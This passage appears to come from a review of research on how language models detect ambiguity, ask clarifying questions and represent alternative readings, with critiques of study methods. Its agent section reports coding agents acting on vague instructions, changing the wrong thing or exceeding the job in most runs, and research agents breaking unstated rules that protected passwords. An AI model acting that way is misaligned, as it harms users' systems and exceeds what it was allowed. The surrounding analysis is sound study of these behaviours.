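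The test of sensitivity used sentences without a strong human preference, such as ones like "Bachi usually meets two professors". The professors may be the same two each time or a different pair. "He likes those two professors" is a natural follow-up only if they are the same, and "It's a different pair each time" only if they vary. Call these follow-ups F₁ and F₂, and the ambiguous sentence S. A control sentence C allows only the first reading, for example "There are two professors whom Bachi usually meets." The researchers then computed

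α = log [P(F₁ | C) / P(F₂ | C)] − log [P(F₁ | S) / P(F₂ | S)]

If α is positive, the model gives the "different pair" follow-up a higher relative probability after the ambiguous sentence than after the control. Unlike the measure in DUST's second experiment, α keeps the direction of the preference. The subtraction also cancels any general advantage one follow-up has over the other. On an expanded set of 110 sentences, α was positive for most sentences even with GPT-2, and the share ranged from 76 to 92 percent across models.

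Kamath and colleagues interpret a positive α as sensitivity to the ambiguity and a larger α as greater sensitivity. But a model could also get a large α by settling on the reading that the control rules out. Suppose F₁ is 20 times as probable as F₂ after the control. If the two are equally probable after the ambiguous sentence, α is 3.0 (using natural logarithms). If F₂ is instead 20 times as probable as F₁, α is 6.0, even though the model strongly favors one reading. A positive α therefore shows that the model has not settled entirely on the control's reading, but the model may still have settled entirely on the other one. A second control that allows only the reading on which the professors vary would test for this.

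The researchers also put a sample of these sentences into AmbiEnt's true-or-false format. Llama 2 13B, whose α had been positive for 92 percent of the sentences, scored 51 percent, and GPT-4 scored 64 percent. Kamath and colleagues suggest that models may register an ambiguity but be unable to make reliable statements about it. GPT-4's contradictory answers on AmbiEnt support this. Llama's results could also come from a strong default, since a model that always defaulted to the second reading would have a positive α and get half of the true-or-false questions right.

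In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) gave seven small or older models a story that fitted one reading of an ambiguous sentence, then measured how unexpected the sentence was. According to the abstract, most models preferred direct scope (which the paper calls surface scope), as people do. In English, the results show this preference for "Every child climbed a tree" but not for "A child climbed every tree". People prefer direct scope even more strongly for the second sentence, taking it to mean that one child climbed all the trees. But for four of the models, that sentence was significantly less unexpected after a story in which different children climbed different trees. The other three showed no reliable difference.

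In both cases, the models favored the story with several children in several trees. They may have had a preference about the stories and not about scope. The measure also captures how well a sentence describes a situation, which is not the same as how a reader interprets the sentence:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(sentence | situation) × P(situation)

Someone who reads that a child climbed every tree also considers how likely each situation was to begin with, so the study provides little evidence of either commitment or inability.

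Fang and colleagues also compared the models with native speakers and learners of English and Chinese. Linguists have generally held that Chinese sentences of this kind allow only direct scope, and people found inverse scope less acceptable in Chinese than in English. Only the two BERT models showed the same difference for both word orders.

### Asking about one pronoun in several ways

The wording of a question can change whether a model appears committed to one reading. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) tested Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 44 sentences like "He attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London", where "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form.

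When asked for all possible referents, Aya always named only one of the two parts, while Qwen named both about half the time. In a multiple-choice version, both models usually picked a single object and rarely chose "any of the above". But when asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous in these sentences, both models answered yes every time. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7 percent of the clear sentences, so they were not just agreeing with the question, although the clear sentences were easy and mentioned only one object that "it" could mean.

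A general inability to recognize the ambiguity does not explain why the models gave single answers for these sentences. The models did have more trouble with the train, which the sentence never mentions but people tend to prefer as the referent. Dang and colleagues did not give people the same prompts, and people might also name just one object when asked what "it" refers to.

### Negation in frontier models

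*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that recent models can decline to choose a reading. It studies sets of rules in which the answer depends on what "not" means. In a simplified example, Ann goes to a party if Ben does not, and Ben goes if Ann does not. The question is whether Ann goes.

Two outcomes fit the rules, one where only Ann goes and one where only Ben goes. Logicians have several conventions for such cases. Under a credulous convention, the answer is yes if Ann goes in at least one consistent outcome, while under a skeptical convention she must go in all of them. Well-founded semantics leaves the answer undefined, because each person's attendance depends on the other's absence and nothing else settles it. Under a fourth convention, "not" means that an attempt to prove something has failed. Here the attempt never finishes, because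 checking whether Ann goes requires checking whether Ben goes, which requires checking whether Ann goes again.

The real test items were longer and used abstract propositions instead of party guests. Of the 120 items, 30 had no circular rules, and the answer to those is yes under every convention. The table shows the other three groups of 30, translated into the party example.

| Question | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
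|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ann go? | Yes | No | Undefined | Cannot be determined |
| Is there cake, if whoever goes brings one? | Yes | Yes | Undefined | Yes |
| Does Ann go, if she goes unless Ben does, Ben unless Cal does, and Cal unless Ann does? | No | Yes | Undefined | Cannot be determined |

In the last case, no outcome fits the rules, so the skeptical answer is trivially yes, since there is no consistent outcome in which Ann doesn't go.

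When the prompt named no convention, the two models gave identical answers to all 120 items. They answered yes when yes was correct in every consistent outcome, and otherwise said that the answer could not be determined. When the prompt named a convention, both models followed it correctly every time, so an inability to apply the alternatives does not explain their default. Explicit instructions overrode the default, as Levinson and Jaszczolt would expect.

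Weaker models behaved differently. On questions like the first one in the table, Llama 3 8B answered yes for 27 of the 30 items. This is weak evidence of commitment, because the model also did badly when told which convention to use, and its written reasoning suggests that it often failed to notice the circular rules. OpenAI's o4-mini said "cannot be determined" for 29 of these items, but it also said this for 18 of the 30 items without circular rules, where the answer was plainly yes. A model that often refuses to choose may therefore still be unable to tell an open question from a settled one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no such mistakes.

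This is good evidence against a general claim that models always pick an answer when the information allows several. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous sentences, because the conflicting alternatives were possible outcomes, one with Ann at the party and one without her, rather than different readings of a sentence. The word "not" did have several readings, and the two models applied a default reading of it without exception. Bao and colleagues also offered "cannot be determined" as one of three possible answers. An assistant that receives an ambiguous request usually has no such list and has to raise that possibility itself.

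## What do models do with underspecified questions and instructions?

A model asked "Who played Annie?" can name one actress, cover several versions of the film or ask which version the user means. Studies of factual questions, programming tasks and longer assignments find that models usually go ahead without asking. The newest agents ask more often than older chatbots did, but they still mostly guess.

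### Recognizing ambiguity and asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether the answers contained clarifying questions. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

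| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

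(The paper's main text gives the Claude models as version 3.5, but one of its appendix tables lists version 4.5.)

Eight of the ten models recognized between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. The main exception was GPT-4, which called nearly every question clear. Yet seven models answered more than 95 percent of the ambiguous questions, and none asked for clarification on more than 5 percent. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognize ambiguity but don't show it in their responses, and suggest that training rewards favor direct answers.

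The models recognized ambiguity less well than this suggests. On average, the ten models called 62 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49 percent of the clear ones. Qwen 2.5 14B barely distinguished the two groups. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 62 percent of the clear questions. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are better evidence of a gap between recognition and behavior, because their rates for the two groups differed by 24 points but they almost never asked for clarification.

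Some of the supposedly clear questions may be ambiguous. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) say in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* that the dataset's annotators were inconsistent about how much uncertainty made a question ambiguous. The prompt for the judging test also counted a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different times or contexts, as almost any question could. But doubtful labels don't explain everything, because GPT-4o also called 65 percent of the dataset's rewritten questions ambiguous, although each was supposed to have only one interpretation.

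The answering test also has problems. Its instruction to answer directly discourages clarifying questions. It also counted a response as an answer even if it covered several interpretations, so naming the actress in every version of *Annie* counted the same as guessing one version, though it may serve the user better than a question would. The labels are slightly inconsistent too. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5 percent of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked for clarification on about 0.3 percent, so about 99 percent of its responses should have been labeled only as answers, but GPT-5 nano labeled 91.7 percent that way.

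Giving the models Wikipedia passages for each question made their answers more accurate but made them seek clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's clarification rate fell from 4.9 to 2.4 percent and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3 to 0.3 percent. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the passages as a sign that the question had an answer. That would be a mistake, because a search that returns a passage about the 1982 film, for example, doesn't show that the user meant that version.

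### Underspecified benchmark questions

Most question-answering benchmarks accept only one answer to each question, perhaps with a few alternative spellings. A model that chooses a different reading from the dataset's gets no credit, even if its answer is correct under that reading. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle estimated how often this could happen. They compared ten models as classifiers, chose Qwen3 4B, and used it to sort 3,824 questions from four benchmarks into fully specified and underspecified ones. The underspecified share ranged from 15.9 percent in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4 percent in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of research.

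These percentages are rough. The classifier correctly classified 71 percent of a test set with existing labels and 77 percent of a smaller set that an expert had checked. If it wrongly flagged 23 percent of clear questions on every benchmark, it would have flagged about 23 percent of TriviaQA even if every question there were clear. It flagged only 15.9 percent, so its error rate must vary between benchmarks.

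Some of the questions the classifier flagged had a clear meaning. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier called it underspecified because historians dispute the father's cause of death, which is uncertainty about a fact.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the flagged questions than on the others in all four benchmarks. But flagged questions might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers had the two models rewrite them. For each question, the rewriter received the original, the classifier's reasons for flagging it and the benchmark's correct answer, and had to produce a clear question with that answer. Each model then answered the other's rewrites, not its own. The table gives the scores for word overlap with the accepted answers.

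| Benchmark | GPT-4o, before → after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

Scores rose in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemini on TriviaQA, where quiz writers have usually supplied enough detail already. (On a second measure, in which a model judged the answers, Gemini improved there too.)

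The gains are an upper bound because the rewriters had the correct answers. For the question in the paper's title, the benchmark's answer is Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City. A rewriter that has seen "Manchester City" can pick the competition, year and measure of wealth that make it correct. An assistant has only the question, so it would have to guess these details or ask about them.

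A rewriter can also give hints. For example, adding that the club plays in sky blue would help a model find the answer without using any of the answer's words. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle found that the questions shared few words with the answers, although the overlap usually increased after rewriting. Measuring word overlap would miss a hint like the sky-blue shirts. A better control would be to rewrite the clear questions with the same access to their answers. If scores on those also rose, part of the gain would come from hints rather than from removing an ambiguity.

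### Semantic collapse in code

Interpretations are easier to count when the output is a program, because an experimenter can run two programs on the same inputs and compare their behavior. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studies semantic collapse, in which repeated samples all follow one interpretation even though the request allows several. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B.

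One example comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For the list "cat", 3 and 7.5, the maximum is 7.5 if any number counts, or 3 if only whole numbers do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind. Every program failed because the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

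To detect collapse, the researchers used the following procedure:

1. Draw a program from the model and run it on a set of test inputs.
2. Draw another program and run it on the same inputs.
3. If any output differs, stop, because the model has produced two interpretations.
4. If all the outputs match, keep drawing programs up to a limit, usually ten. If they all agree, count the task as collapsed.

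Collapse is harmful only if the shared behavior is not what the user wanted, and the samples look the same either way. In these experiments, the benchmark's tests define what the user wanted, so the programs for the mixed list count as harmful collapse even though another user might have wanted that behavior. The procedure also ignores anything the model writes about its program, so a note such as "I assume that decimals count" would help the user but not affect the result.

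The main experiment used three altered versions of MBPP, in which the task descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The figures show the percentage of tasks that collapsed with 10 and with 25 samples.

| Model | Ambiguous, 10 → 25 | Incomplete, 10 → 25 | Contradictory, 10 → 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% → 52.6% | 66.1% → 59.5% | 64.6% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3% → 43.9% | 56.1% → 48.4% | 57.1% → 50.3% |
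| Qwen3 32B | 73.0% → 23.8% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 57.4% → 50.0% |

With ten samples, then, between 50 and 73 percent of the underspecified tasks produced only one behavior. (Qwen3's published pass rates on the incomplete tasks are identical to GPT-4.1 mini's at all four sample sizes, so its figures there may contain a copying error.)

Ten matching programs are weak evidence that a model has only one interpretation. If other behaviors have a combined probability of ε, the chance that k samples miss them all is

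(1 − ε)^k

With ten samples, this falls below 5 percent only when ε is above about 26 percent. With 25 samples, the threshold for ε is about 11 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for one run of MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop from 73.0 to 23.8 percent for Qwen3 shows how much sample size can matter. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the output less varied than sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities would.

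Underspecified descriptions made the programs more varied on average, which is further evidence against a simple collapse. Two samples were 2.79 times as likely to behave differently on a random test input, though the extra variety was concentrated in some of the tasks.

Much of the collapse on ambiguous tasks was also harmless. For GPT-4.1 mini, 50.3 percent of these tasks collapsed, but only 23.0 percent collapsed on a wrong behavior. Of the contradictory tasks, 57.1 percent collapsed, and 49.7 percent collapsed on a wrong behavior. This difference is not surprising, because a contradictory description may give no way to tell which requirement the tests will enforce, and even a careful programmer would fail many of those tasks without asking for clarification.

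Across all models and three versions of MBPP, harmful collapse affected between 23 and 55 percent of tasks, compared with 10 to 16 percent with the original descriptions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, underspecification barely changed the rate, which stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 times its original level. One reason may be that these problems include sample inputs and outputs, which can settle what the altered text leaves open. They are also hard enough that models often converged on a wrong program even when the description was complete.

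Harmful collapse matters most for tools that ask a question when a model's samples disagree. ClarifyGPT, for example, samples several programs and asks a question if they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated this method with GPT-4.1 mini, using another model to play the user. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the original descriptions. But on 23.0 percent of tasks, the samples agreed on a wrong behavior from the start, so the method returned a wrong program without asking a question.

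By the end of the conversations, harmful collapse had risen to 48.7 percent. The simulation ends a conversation only when the programs agree, so every task finishes either correct (51.3 percent) or in agreement on something wrong (48.7 percent). The rise therefore doesn't show that asking made things worse. The choice of questions is a more serious problem. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists and never mention the mistake that both programs share.

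*CONTRA* (2026) argues that the same method also produces unnecessary questions, because programs can differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task or already settled by the description. *CONTRA* instead starts with possible questions, discards those that are irrelevant or already answered, and checks whether different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. This approach selected questions more accurately than the methods it was compared with, using models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

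### Agents that act on instructions

Whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the user needs 10 seconds to answer a question and a minute to correct a wrong guess. With a 90/10 split between two readings, the model should guess, because the expected loss is only 6 seconds. With a 60/40 split, the expected loss is 24 seconds, so it should ask. If a mistake would take five hours to repair, the model should ask even at 99/1, where the expected loss is 3 minutes.

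Agents that can change files and run commands often get unclear instructions where a wrong guess could do damage, and they don't seem to adjust enough for this. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action and the target (for example, "the old one" might fit several objects) and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared live one.

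When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. Cues that a mistake would have wide consequences barely reduced how often they acted. The researchers had turned off the step where a person approves each action, so a user might catch some of these errors in normal use. Only one in 32 instructions was fully explicit, so the figures describe behavior under mostly vague instructions.

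*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents asked for clarification. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing piece of information. Five models (two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, plus GLM-5.3) ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent asked for clarification.

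| Type of information | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as what to produce from a file | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, such as which data is off limits | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Agents asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. An agent can act on a plausible reading of an ambiguous goal, but it may have nothing to start on when the goal is missing. Agents asked least often when constraints were missing, probably because nothing in the instruction shows that a rule is absent. They completed 77.5 percent of those tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke an unstated rule every time. Expecting an agent to guess every such rule would be unfair, but some of the rules protected passwords and other secrets, which an agent has reason to treat carefully anyway.

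The harness affected the rate of asking more than the model did. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. A low rate therefore can't be attributed to the model or its training alone.

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average under full instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. The rate with full instructions was 76.5 percent, so most of the loss came from runs in which the agent never asked.

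Missing details can also do damage when an agent's work doesn't change anything on a computer. A deep research agent searches for sources over many steps and writes a report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents on research questions with details removed. When all the important details were gone, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 12.6 to 18.1 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark. It stated an assumption on 7.6 to 32.6 percent, and on the remaining 55 to 74 percent it didn't indicate that anything was missing. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked on 2 percent or less. DR Tulu's public version doesn't support follow-up messages, so asking would have achieved little there.

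When one question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery was shortened to leave out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The graders marked each report against the original question, so even an excellent answer to the shortened question could lose points. The drop measures how far the report strayed from what the user needed. The citations supported the reports' claims about as often as before, so citation accuracy did not reveal the problem.

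Many of these questions resemble "Don't spend too much" more than the telescope sentence, but the agents still filled in the missing details. As questions became vaguer, more of the words in the agents' search queries came from neither the user nor anything the agents had found. Wen and colleagues attribute these words to what the model learned in training. When an agent stated an assumption, its report usually lost more quality than when it stated none. But agents may notice an omission mainly when it is serious, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

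These rates are higher than those in Su and Cardie's study, but the tasks are too different to show that newer models ask for clarification more often. One direct comparison showed no steady increase. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that had to place pieces according to a partner's instructions. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6 percent of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8 percent and the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8 percent.

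### What happens when models ask

Current models can ask useful questions when told to. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects from real freelance jobs and gave models an incomplete request for each. They told the models to clarify important details with a simulated client before writing any code. They then tested two of the models under three conditions.

| Model | No questions allowed | After asking the client | Complete requirements from the start |
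|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are the share of projects that passed every test. For both models, asking questions closed more than half of the gap to the score with complete requirements, so an inability to ask good questions can't fully explain why agents so seldom ask unprompted. GPT-6 Astra had the best result after asking, at 67 percent. Some of the remaining failures came from programming errors, since a quarter or more of the projects failed at least one test even with complete requirements. Others came from misunderstanding. When the researchers asked afterwards about requirements that the client had fully explained, the models got between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of them wrong.

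A model can also ask the right question and then make poor use of the reply. *FinInteract* (2026) tested twelve models on ambiguous financial questions, with and without the chance to question a simulated user. Being able to ask improved accuracy only for GPT-5 and one Gemini model. GPT-4o asked in 99 percent of cases, nearly always about the right kind of ambiguity, but most of its errors afterward were refusals to commit to an answer. Seven of the twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, answered only 50 questions in each condition, so the study could have missed small gains for them.

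A high rate of asking is a poor target by itself, because a model could reach it by questioning every request. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. On a test that also included clear instructions, it correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarification 84 percent of the time. Some of the other methods in that comparison asked at similar rates but differed considerably in how well they chose when to ask.

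## Do models represent readings that they do not express?

When a model acts on one reading of a request and never mentions another, the other reading may be missing from its activations, or it may be there without affecting the answer. A model that lacks the other reading would have to learn it, while a model that already represents it may only need training that connects it to the answer.

A model could recognize "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" as a textbook example of ambiguity without representing both readings, one in which Danny has the telescope and one in which Andrei does. It could also give some weight to both readings without anything in its activations marking the sentence as ambiguous. Most of the research has looked for information about whether a sentence is ambiguous, rather than what its readings are.

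### Probes and directions

At each layer and token, a model's activations form a list of numbers, h, which is usually thousands of entries long. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labeled sentences and test the probe on others. High accuracy shows that something in the activations correlates with the label, but not what it is or whether the model uses it.

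A difference-in-means direction requires no fitting. Researchers pair each ambiguous sentence with a clear rewrite, subtract the activations for the clear one from those for the ambiguous one, and average over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(ambiguousᵢ) − h(clearᵢ)]

They can then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. This method, called steering, can show that a direction affects behavior, which a probe cannot, but a large enough multiple may also produce behavior that the model would never show otherwise.

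### Probing the telescope sentence

*Trick or Neat* compares probes with direct questions. Its 1,097 syntactic test sentences are variations on eight originals, such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope." Changing "telescope" to "binoculars" leaves both readings plausible. The researchers labeled versions with words such as "book" or "gyroscope" unambiguous, because people don't use those things to see.

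Four instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters classified sentences as ambiguous or unambiguous. Their accuracy, averaged over eight prompts, was 36 percent for Mistral, 44 percent for Qwen 2.5, 46 percent for Llama 3 and 53 percent for Gemma. Gemma called nearly every sentence ambiguous, and doing so for all of them would have scored 51 percent. The labels also put the models at a disadvantage. "The man saw the woman with the book" is labelled unambiguous although it has two possible syntactic structures, so a model that went by grammar alone would get it wrong.

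The researchers then trained probes on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. From the fifth layer on, the probes' accuracy was 90 percent or higher at the last noun and the final punctuation mark. At the end of the prompt, where the model computes the start of its answer, accuracy was 85 to 90 percent from the twelfth layer on. The researchers concluded that models seem to encode information about ambiguity but do not use it effectively.

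That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the label depends mainly on the last noun. A probe could do well by detecting whether the noun is an optical instrument, even if the model hasn't combined that noun with the rest of the sentence. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't solve this if their nouns resemble the ones in the training set.

The results for earlier words are another reason for caution. Probes scored 60 to 70 percent at the first noun and the verb. These models process text from left to right, so their activations at "saw" contain no information about a later noun. Those scores must come from something else, such as unequal numbers of ambiguous and clear sentences or other differences in wording.

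A better test would change the verb so that the noun no longer predicts the label. "The man hit the woman with the book" is ambiguous, while "The man married the woman with the telescope" has only one likely reading. A probe that had only learned to detect optical instruments would get both wrong.

The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the probes learned from labeled examples and the prompted models had none. The researchers suggest that memorization may play a part. When they asked the models to explain the readings, only Qwen and Llama did so accurately, and only for the original sentences and versions with synonyms. The models sometimes repeated the explanation for the original sentence when asked about a variant.

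### Probing questions

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used much more varied material. They trained probes on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested them on 1,000 of each. The questions came from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, whose ambiguous questions leave out a time or place. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes classified 91 to 97 percent of the questions correctly. Models do far worse when asked directly about AmbigQA questions, as Su and Cardie found.

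Much of the signal came from a few neurons (here, single positions in the list of activations). One of Gemma's neurons had the largest weight on both datasets. But Zhang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a question, so a difference in question length can look like a signal of ambiguity.

Some neurons in models of this kind have a very large value at the first token and small values everywhere else. Suppose such a neuron has a value of 300 at the first token and 0 at the others. Its average over all tokens is 30 for a question with 10 tokens and 20 for one with 15. If the clear questions are longer because they state the missing date or place, a cutoff at 25 would separate the two groups without any information about meaning. This could also explain why the same neurons stood out on both datasets. Repeating the test with ambiguous and clear questions of equal length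 would show how much of the accuracy remains without a difference in length.

Zhang and colleagues also report that changing these neurons could make a model abstain instead of answering, where abstaining included asking for clarification and refusing. They built the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions where the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered. The direction may therefore promote abstaining whether or not the question is ambiguous.

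### Steering judgments of ambiguity

Matched pairs reduce these problems. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) used 907 training pairs based on AmbiEnt. For example, they paired "John and Anna are married" with "John and Anna are both married" and, separately, with "John and Anna are married to each other". They computed one difference-in-means direction each for pragmatic, lexical, scopal and syntactic ambiguity.

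To see whether a direction mattered, they asked a model whether a sentence s was ambiguous and measured how strongly it favored "Yes":

ψ(s) = log P(Yes | s) − log P(No | s)

For each sentence, they measured ψ with the direction added and with it subtracted, and took the difference as the effect of steering. Selectivity is the average effect on ambiguous sentences minus the average effect on their clear counterparts. For example, if steering changed ψ by an average of 1.5 for ambiguous sentences and 1.1 for clear ones, selectivity would be 0.4. A direction that made "Yes" more likely by the same amount for every sentence would have a selectivity of zero.

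The directions were selective, most clearly in the lower-middle layers, but Nikas and colleagues describe the effect as weak. They took the activations from just after the word "Answer:" in a prompt that required "Yes" or "No", so the directions may reflect the answer the model was about to give as well as whatever in the sentence led to it.

One of their examples shows that steering can mislead by making a model talk about ambiguity without uncovering a genuine second reading. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the model correctly chose 1935 and said there was no ambiguity. With an ambiguity direction added, it called the question slightly ambiguous and invented a 15th Dalai Lama born in 1965, a year that was among the answer choices.

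### DART

Nikas and colleagues then used the directions in training. Their method, DART (Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning), trains a model to answer questions while discouraging changes to its activations outside the ambiguity directions. It builds on LoRA, a common technique that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. For each training question, DART minimizes

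loss = (1 − λ) × answer loss + λ × ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

The change from the original activations h₀ to the new ones h is h − h₀. P picks out the part of this change that lies within the space of the four ambiguity directions, and I − P picks out the rest. If the activations had only two numbers, and the first was the ambiguity direction, a change of (3, 4) would have a penalty of 4², or 16, because the 3 would add nothing to the penalty. The weight λ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. When that probability is low, training mainly improves the answer, and as it rises, the penalty matters more.

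The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. Lower calibration error and higher word overlap with the accepted answers are better.

| Method | Calibration error | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering only | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| LoRA without the penalty | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

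DART had the lowest calibration error, but ordinary LoRA achieved 92 percent of its improvement (0.416 of 0.453). The ambiguity directions lowered the error by 0.046 more than random directions did, which is the fairest test of them. On a measure that combines calibration with how useful the confidence is for decisions, DART and ordinary LoRA were practically equal, at 0.778 and 0.777.

The directions thus seem to contain information useful for estimating confidence, but that information may not be about ambiguity. A model could become better calibrated by lowering its confidence on difficult or unfamiliar questions. Nikas and colleagues did not separate ambiguity from difficulty or other kinds of uncertainty, and they describe any conclusion that models cleanly represent ambiguity as preliminary. Even a perfect ambiguity direction would show only that a sentence has several readings, not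 what they are.

### The senses of a word

Regneri and colleagues used invented words to examine the readings themselves. In their small models, a clarifying word moved the activations at the end of a sentence towards one meaning of an ambiguous word such as "structalade", but had almost no such effect for a general word such as "papango".

Their measure uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Let x be the activations for "This is another structalade, like the other one", and let x₁ be those for the same sentence with "marmelade" instead of "one". Let y₁ be the activations for "This is another marmelade, like the other one". The corresponding activations for "structure" are x₂ and y₂. The shift is then

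shift = ½ {[cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x, y₁)] + [cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x, y₂)]}

If adding "marmelade" raised the similarity to the marmalade sentence from 0.60 to 0.75, and adding "structure" raised the similarity to the structure sentence from 0.70 to 0.75, the shift would be 0.10.

The result for "papango" is hard to interpret because cosine similarity can't go above 1. If the "papango" sentence already has a similarity of 0.97 to both the mango sentence and the papaya sentence, the shift can be at most 0.03. The researchers had chosen these word pairs for their high similarity in the original texts. On a scale from −1 to 1, mango and papaya scored 0.90, while pairs for the ambiguous words scored slightly below zero. The models may therefore have settled on one of the fruits without a detectable shift. Regneri and colleagues' other explanation is that models leave a general word open when more detail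 would not affect what comes next.

The result for ambiguous words needs a further control. The clarifying sentence contains the word "marmelade", which could make its activations more like those for the marmalade sentence regardless of what "structalade" means. Replacing "structalade" with an unrelated word would show how much of the shift comes from this overlap.

When nothing in the sentence favored either meaning, the activations for ambiguous words were closer to those for the more common of the two original words. These models therefore had something like a default reading before producing any output. The rarer meaning may still have been present, since the same activations can combine two meanings in unequal proportions.

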